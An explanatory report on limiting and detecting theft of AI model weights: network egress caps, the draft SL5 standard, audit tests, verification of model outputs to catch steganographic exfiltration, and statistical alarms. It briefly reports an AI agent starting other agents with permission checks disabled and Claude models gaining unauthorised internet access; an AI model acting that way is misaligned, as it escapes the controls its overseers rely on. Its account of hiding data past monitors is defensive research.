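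When a partner cloud serves a model, the weights are outside the developer's network, so the developer's own egress limit doesn't cover them and each partner needs its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure among the platforms that serve its main models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners to have equivalent security controls and names nine, including audit logging and penetration testing. Egress limits are not among the nine, although the list may be incomplete.

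A cap that the partner operates also gives no protection against the partner's own staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this promise covers teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Confidential computing can reduce this dependence by keeping the weights encrypted until the processors have proved which software they are running. Anthropic's white paper on one such design, called confidential inference, covers how to deliver the model to the machines. The technology still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. The second gap matters because a cloud company has physical access to all of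 its machines.

### Approved full copies

For occasional transfers, such as a release or a backup, an encrypted drive is safer than a temporary exception to the cap. Equipment inside the zone encrypts the weights so that the receiving site's hardware can decrypt them but the courier can't. Two people approve the export, and the receiving site confirms that the drive has arrived.

Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the outbound limit. They also want two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest of five clearance levels.

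These copies don't count towards the daily cap, so the operator needs a separate record that tracks each one until somebody loads or destroys it. The list of permitted keys should be on hardware that the exporting server can't change. Otherwise, a thief who controls the server could encrypt the drive with their own key. The thief would still have to get hold of the drive, which makes this a problem of physical security.

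### Choosing the mechanism

The common mechanisms differ greatly in how well they hold up once a thief controls the servers.

| Mechanism | After a thief takes over the servers | What else would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Software quota on each server | No protection | – |
| Rules in a cloud provider's network | Cap holds | Stolen cloud administrator credentials |
| Limit set on a router or firewall | Cap holds | A software flaw or stolen password on the device |
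| Link that physically cannot go faster | Maximum rate holds | Tampering on site, or another way out |
| Dedicated byte counter | Total holds | Tampering on site, a design flaw, or another way out |

Software quotas still help prevent accidents, and they show which job is using up the allowance. But software checks are easy to switch off, and this can happen without an attacker. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report, describes an AI agent working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started others with their permission checks disabled. Nobody was monitoring them, and staff noticed only because one deleted a large number of jobs.

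Routers and firewalls are separate from the servers, which is an improvement. But they are also complicated computers, and Mandiant has found attackers who had hidden on this kind of equipment for more than a year. The operator can reduce the risk by allowing changes only from a console in a guarded room, connected by its own cable.

A slow link has no settings to change if its hardware can't go faster. Configuring a gigabit port to run at 10 Mbit/s only creates another software limit. The available hardware speeds are also far apart. A serial line at 115,200 bits per second carries about 1 GB a day, while the slowest common Ethernet standard, at 10 Mbit/s, carries 108 GB. The operator's limit of 6.75 GB a day, an average of 625 kbit/s, falls between the two.

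A dedicated counter on the outgoing line can enforce the exact figure. It adds up the bytes and breaks the connection when the day's budget is used up. This task is so simple that the device needs no operating system or remote access, and engineers can examine the whole design. The device should keep its total through a power cut and leave the line disconnected if it fails. Raising the budget should require two people to be physically present.

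The operator in the example could combine this counter with a 10 Mbit/s link. The counter would limit the total to 6.75 GB a day, and the link would leave ample capacity for busy hours. If the counter failed, stealing a 4-bit copy would still take 4.6 days because of the link alone.

### One count for all connections

Separate caps on separate connections add up. If the operator allows 6.75 GB a day each for customer answers, logs, administration and diagnostic reports to suppliers, a thief can take 27 GB a day, which is more than the 25 GB limit that would protect a 2-bit copy. For this reason, RAND applies its SL4 limit to all continuous connections together.

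It is simplest to send all outgoing data through one counter. If that isn't practical, the operator can divide the budget into fixed shares, each with its own counter, for example 5.5 GB for customers, 1 GB for logs and 0.25 GB for administration. Fixed shares waste some capacity, but the counters don't have to exchange messages, which an attacker could falsify. A spare emergency line has to pass through the same counter or stay unplugged. Many servers also have a management chip with its own network port, which is easy to forget and works even when the server is off.

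In a rented cloud, data can leave without passing through the line where traffic is counted. A person with the right credentials can tell the provider to copy a storage volume to another customer's account, and the data travels over the provider's internal network. Anthropic lists two controls that address this. One blocks attempts to write weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The other rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Both depend on the cloud provider's software, so a cap in a rented cloud can't be as strong as one on a cable that the developer controls.

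### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public specification of an egress limit is the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026 and released more widely in May. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. One of those controls, "Prevent Exfiltration", requires organisations to stop data from leaking out and to test whether they have succeeded. For AI developers, the draft adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave each enclave.

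The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world, so a thief who gets weights out of an enclave must still cross a second boundary. The network therefore can't host a public service. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company largely avoids the conflict between a low cap and customer traffic.

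The draft's condition that models be much larger than their necessary output is then easier to meet. To keep the output small, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave remove the model's hidden reasoning and combine results before sending them. They also suggest sending out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave can carry out.

The draft leaves open how low the limit should be, to be settled according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. It does say that the limit should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", which is demanding, because a rate cap only delays a thief whom nobody notices. For the theft of even the 62.5 GB copy of the example model to take three years, the cap would have to be 57 MB a day, close to RAND's 1% rule. That is enough for about 950 plans a day, each 10,000 words long and about 60 KB in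 size. An automated laboratory could probably work within that limit, though it couldn't move raw data out for analysis.

The standard causes the most difficulty for training across several sites. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. The authors acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible under this rule. They suggest one speculative alternative, in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients once a day on physical media. The example model's gradients, at 2 TB, would fit easily on a drive. But sites that now synchronise every minute would go from 1,440 exchanges a day to one, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would train well that way. A developer whose largest run needs more electricity than one site can supply might have to choose between doing the run and following the standard.

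The rule may be relaxed. The draft asks for evidence on whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states if the traffic passes through several encryption devices in a row. It already allows such links between other parts of the isolated network, with at least two devices from different suppliers. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own room or rack.

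### What developers disclose

Anthropic's public account of its egress limits has changed little since it announced them in May 2025. At the time, Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and, in the accompanying report, more experimental than its other new controls. To set them up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already improved its ability to detect attacks. It expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time", which implies that it had not yet done so. It also reported that it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks, and that it still had exceptions and bypasses to its security controls to resolve.

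By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary" and described network-level restrictions that make theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is modest, because a cap that stretched the theft from half an hour to half a day would satisfy it, and it refers to the full weights, not to a compressed copy. Anthropic gives no figure for the cap in the report, and says its protections don't cover state attackers with capabilities such as new attack methods built on unknown software flaws.

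The August 2026 report again lists egress limits among ten notable controls, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten and didn't say which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limit has known weaknesses. Any such limit becomes harder to maintain as new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, a trend the report notes.

OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 Standard. According to its acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents, so their involvement isn't evidence that any of these companies enforces such a limit.

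Outsiders can't work out an exfiltration time from Anthropic's published descriptions. They would need to know the cap, the connections it covers, the exceptions in force and whether partner clouds apply the same limit. Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out details partly to avoid informing attackers, and the full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the trust to request an outside review of its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted with regret that the trust had not done so for the August report.

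A developer could reveal more without helping a thief much. It could state the largest share of the weights that can leave in a month by any network route, and have an outside auditor confirm the figure. A thief would learn the minimum time a theft would take, but not how to get past the equipment.

### Checking that the cap holds

Network boundaries often have gaps that their operators don't know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had given the models access to the internet. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before a retrospective review uncovered the problem. The incidents did not involve model weights, but an operator could misconfigure an egress limit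 in a similar way.

An assessor can find many such holes from records and a site visit:

- Compare the list of machines that can read the weights with the map of the boundary. Include backups, crash files and partner sites.
- Trace every outgoing cable and add up how much data each could carry if the counter failed.
- Ask who can raise the cap and from where, how many exceptions are in force and when each one expires.
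- Compare the counter's daily totals with those of the network provider at the other end of the line, which a thief inside the zone can't easily alter.
- Match every approved full copy with a receipt or a record of its destruction.

The assessor should then observe a test of whether the cap stops real traffic. With the operator's permission, testers get administrator rights on a server inside the zone, since a serious thief would have them too. They create a file of random bytes, which is as hard to compress as encrypted weights and harmless if it leaks. During planned maintenance, while other sites serve customers, they send the file over every connection at once to a receiver outside the zone, which measures how much data arrives. In the example, the total data leaving the zone in a day, including all other traffic, should not exceed 6.75 GB.

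The testers should repeat the attempt around the daily reset, when two days' allowances of data may leave within a few hours. They should also cut the power to the counter and switch to the spare line, because operators rarely test a limit under those conditions, and a thief would have reason to cause such a fault if it disabled the cap.

Under the SL5 draft, each organisation decides how often to run these tests. Testing once a quarter and after every network change would be a sensible minimum, and simple checks can run more often. Anthropic already runs automatic tests on some new infrastructure code, for example to confirm that two machines barred from exchanging traffic still can't.

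A different test can help estimate T, the time it takes to detect and stop a theft. Testers send out a small amount of random data each day without telling the security team, and record how long the team takes to cut the connection. If the team needs 15 days instead of the assumed ten, the cap that protects a 4-bit copy falls from 50 GB a day to 33 GB. The operator should treat even the measured time as optimistic, because a skilled thief would try harder than the testers to stay hidden.

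## Detecting theft below the limit and covering other routes

An egress limit only delays a thief, so the operator still has to notice the theft and cut the connection. Under the example's cap of 6.75 GB a day, the operator has at least 74 days to do so before a thief can get a full 4-bit copy of the model out.

### Fast theft and slow theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts by speed. In its example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 4-bit copy of the example model, each server sends 50 MB, which takes four seconds at 100 Mbit/s. No security team can react that quickly, so the defence has to be a cap that all the servers share. A theft that lasts days or weeks gives people time to respond, and one that lasts years may finish after the model is obsolete.

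A thief who took the full 6.75 GB allowed each day would stop the service, and the operator would start looking for the cause within hours. Customers' compressed answers average 5 GB a day, so a more patient thief could take the remaining 1.75 GB without disrupting the service. Stealing the 4-bit copy would then take 286 days, and the 62.5 GB copy 36 days. An operator who checks the daily total could still detect this theft, because the total would stay at the cap instead of rising and falling with the number of customers.

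A thief can also use steganography, hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accomplices' accounts. This adds no bytes to the outgoing traffic, so a byte counter can't detect it and the operator has to examine the answers.

In 2024, Karvonen proposed a simple way to detect theft below the limit. A small language model reads all outgoing text and flags anything to which it assigns a low probability, such as weights written out as strings of odd words. The filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. If the operator lets through 100 MB of flagged text a day, a thief who uses all of it needs 20,000 days to steal 2 TB, or 625 days for the 62.5 GB copy. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a capable thief can hide messages in text natural enough to pass such a filter.

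### Recomputing the model's answers

Their own method checks whether the model would have written the answer. A service picks tokens using random numbers, which are all computed from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same tokens. A thief who changes an answer to carry data has to replace some of those tokens with different ones.

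The system has three steps:

1. A gateway server records every question and answer, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated verification server picks records at random and recalculates them with trusted software.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ more than they should.

A verification server can typically check an answer three to ten times faster than a model can write it, because the model writes one token at a time, while the server already has the whole answer and can process every position at once. The server also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If a thief has altered 1% of the answers, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the service sends. To include at least 100 altered answers with the same confidence, the sample has to be 12,460.

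Honest answers don't match perfectly, because the processors' rounding varies slightly with how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost tied, this variation can reverse their ranking. Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points they compared, the answers all continued with the same token. For Llama-3.1-8B on a server they controlled, the figure was 99.8%.

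The verification server therefore estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and a normal amount of rounding noise. A token whose likelihood is above a chosen threshold counts as safe. A token below the threshold counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices before the random draw (the top eight in the main experiment), and as dangerous otherwise.

This also limits how much data a thief can hide in an answer. If the verification server would accept any of k tokens at some position, the choice between them can convey at most log<sub>2</sub> k bits, which is zero when it would accept only one. Adding up these limits over the answer gives a maximum that holds for every method of hiding data, including ones nobody has invented yet.

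### How much this slows a thief

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With verification, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text's capacity for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. That slows the theft more than 200-fold. If a service sends 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one.

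The slowdown is 200-fold only if the thief could otherwise use every bit of the text. Brown and colleagues assumed that hidden data could make up only a tenth of it, which would make the slowdown about 20-fold. The 0.5% is also an upper bound, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to achieve much less.

The running example's service sends 100 GB of text a day before compression, so 0.5% is 500 MB a day. At that rate, even a thief who could collect every customer's answers would need 1,000 days for the 4-bit copy and 125 days for the 62.5 GB copy. A stolen model may stay ahead of free ones for roughly seven months. Stealing the 4-bit copy would take far longer than that, but the 62.5 GB copy would take only about four months, so an operator worried about extreme compression still has to catch the thief.

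Verification covers only answers. If the operator reserves 1.25 GB a day for logs and administration, a thief can send more than twice as much through those connections as through verified answers. It makes sense to cut these allowances first and to accept only fixed formats on those connections. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend releasing an answer only if it matches an incoming question, which stops a thief from using customers' spare capacity for fake traffic.

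The same check also finds ordinary faults. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, develops it to confirm that a provider runs a model as specified. According to Rinberg and colleagues, it can detect within 300 tokens that a server is using a 4-bit copy instead of the full-precision model. Operators therefore have a reason to run the check even if no one tries to steal the weights.

### What the scheme relies on

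The guarantee holds only if the thief can't interfere with the checking:

- The verification server runs its code honestly. It could run different software from the main servers, under a separate team.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief can't choose or influence the seeds.
- No data leaves by other signals, such as the timing of replies. The operator can send replies at a steady pace to close that route.

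The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the protected zone. It sends out only a verdict on each answer, so its egress limit can be very low.

The paper is inconsistent about whether attackers can choose seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose them, but its detailed assumptions rule this out because a thief could use the choice to communicate. An operator should follow the stricter assumption and not let customers set seeds.

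The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. In this method, a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any token that is likely enough, which would leave more room for hidden data. Longer prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made verification only slightly less effective.

### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

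The method's false-positive rate is unclear. The abstract gives a rate below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, but the paper's list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, which is a hundred times lower. Both rates are per token, so a sample of 12,460 answers with 500 tokens each would contain about 620 false positives at the lower rate and 62,000 at the higher one. The security team can't treat every flagged token as an intrusion, and Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to combine the flags.

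Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) confirmed the problem in a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, which tested raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. With four open models, the alarm flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. It also missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seeds.

Their alternative gathers evidence over many answers. It looks for answers with a mismatch where the leading tokens were not close to a tie, since rounding rarely explains those. The operator first measures how often honest answers contain such a mismatch and takes a cautious upper estimate, q. The evidence starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by

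1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ, the strength of its reaction, before it sees the answer.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one without halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. If a thief raises the share of mismatched answers to half, the evidence typically passes 200 after about ten answers.

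The alarm goes off at 200. When the average factor is at most 1, the chance of reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200 (0.5%), no matter how long the monitor runs. The risk that q is too low adds at most another 0.5%, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The actual monitor runs seven versions of this calculation, each with its own definition of a close tie, and averages them.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught the attacker without the seeds in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. When the attacker knew the seeds, the monitor caught every theft with Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but caught none within 250 answers with Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits.

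In the running example, 0.030 bits per token would be about 95 MB a day if the thief could use every answer. The 4-bit copy would take over 14 years to steal, and the 62.5 GB copy 1.8 years. Longer monitoring might catch such a thief sooner, but not if the mismatches stay within the rate the monitor treats as normal.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues got these results by resampling a few hundred real answers per model into 1,000 streams, so results on a real service could differ. The 1% guarantee also assumes that customers keep asking similar questions and that the model and software stay the same. After an update, the operator has to measure q again.

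### Responding to an alarm

A statistical alarm is a reason to investigate, and the first response should do little harm if the alarm is false. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing the output of suspected accounts or servers, then isolating machines that keep producing suspicious answers and examining their code and access logs. Staff can contact the customers concerned, who may have an innocent explanation. If several systems raise related alarms, the company should treat them as one incident.

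Slowing individual accounts does little if the thief can open new ones, so the operator also needs to verify customers' identities. To protect privacy, the operator can count each account's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym and examine the account more closely only when the count is high.

Lowering the cap for the whole service slows the theft in proportion. At 675 MB a day, a tenth of the example's normal cap, stealing the 4-bit copy would take two years. The operator could move customers with less urgent work to a weaker model during the investigation. It should decide in advance who may do this and who may cut the connection completely.

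A stricter option is to hold each answer until it passes the check, and to regenerate any answer that fails. Checking an answer is three to ten times faster than generating it, so this would increase computation by roughly 10% to 33% and make customers wait longer.

After cutting the connection, the operator can use the counter's daily totals to put an upper limit on how much was stolen. If the theft began 20 days earlier, at most 135 GB has left. That is about a quarter of a 4-bit copy but more than twice the 62.5 GB copy, so the operator can't rule out that the thief has a damaged but repairable model. A thief who gets back in may need only the remaining 365 GB, which takes 54 days at the full cap instead of 74.

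### Watermarks and changing weights

If a copy gets out, a watermark can show where it came from. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to the weights in one layer of a model to encode 128 bits, enough to record a time and a data centre or server. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the message without errors.

They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. The fine-tuning was also very light, about an eight-hundredth of the retraining they used to repair compressed copies of a small model. Heavy compression followed by that much retraining might well destroy the mark. The developer also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark, which is unlikely if a government runs the model in secret. Still, watermarking costs almost nothing, and a different mark for each site would help investigators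 find where the weights leaked.

Brown and colleagues also tried transforming the weights periodically, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but an attacker who adapted to this defence could largely undo it.

### Routes a network cap does not cover

Because someone can carry the weights out on a storage device, the operator should encrypt every drive, keep the keys in hardware that won't release them, and search people and equipment at the exit. The keys need as much protection as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup needs only the key, and a typical key is 32 bytes long, far too small for any egress limit to stop.

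Staff at a partner's data centre can get physical access to machines that hold the weights. Large cloud companies design their servers so that their own administrators can't log in to a customer's machine, but this may not stop a skilled team that has physical control of the hardware. The proper safeguard is confidential computing that also withstands physical attack. Until products offer that, a developer can keep its most valuable models at sites it controls.

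An intruder may not need to copy the weights. Someone who can send unrestricted questions to the model where it already runs can use it to plan a cyberattack, and the answers may come to a few kilobytes. Developers should require strong authentication for internal use as well, give few people access to versions without safeguards, and log and monitor what everyone asks.

A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is known as distillation. The US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned about this on 8 September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Fox News reports that Anthropic has similarly accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

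At 2 KB per answer, 16 million answers are 32 GB of text, or 1.6 GB after 20-fold compression. That is less than a quarter of what the example's cap allows in one day, so the cap doesn't prevent distillation. The useful safeguards are checking customers' identities, limiting each customer's use, looking for accounts that act together, and withholding the model's token probabilities. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original, so attackers who can distill a model still have reason to steal its weights.

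Algorithmic insights, such as training techniques, can leak in a conversation or from a screen a visitor can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They list 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, and the experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk and recruited insiders, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Their main safeguard is compartmentalization, in which each employee learns only the part of a project their work requires. At the highest security levels, this can extend to separate buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel.
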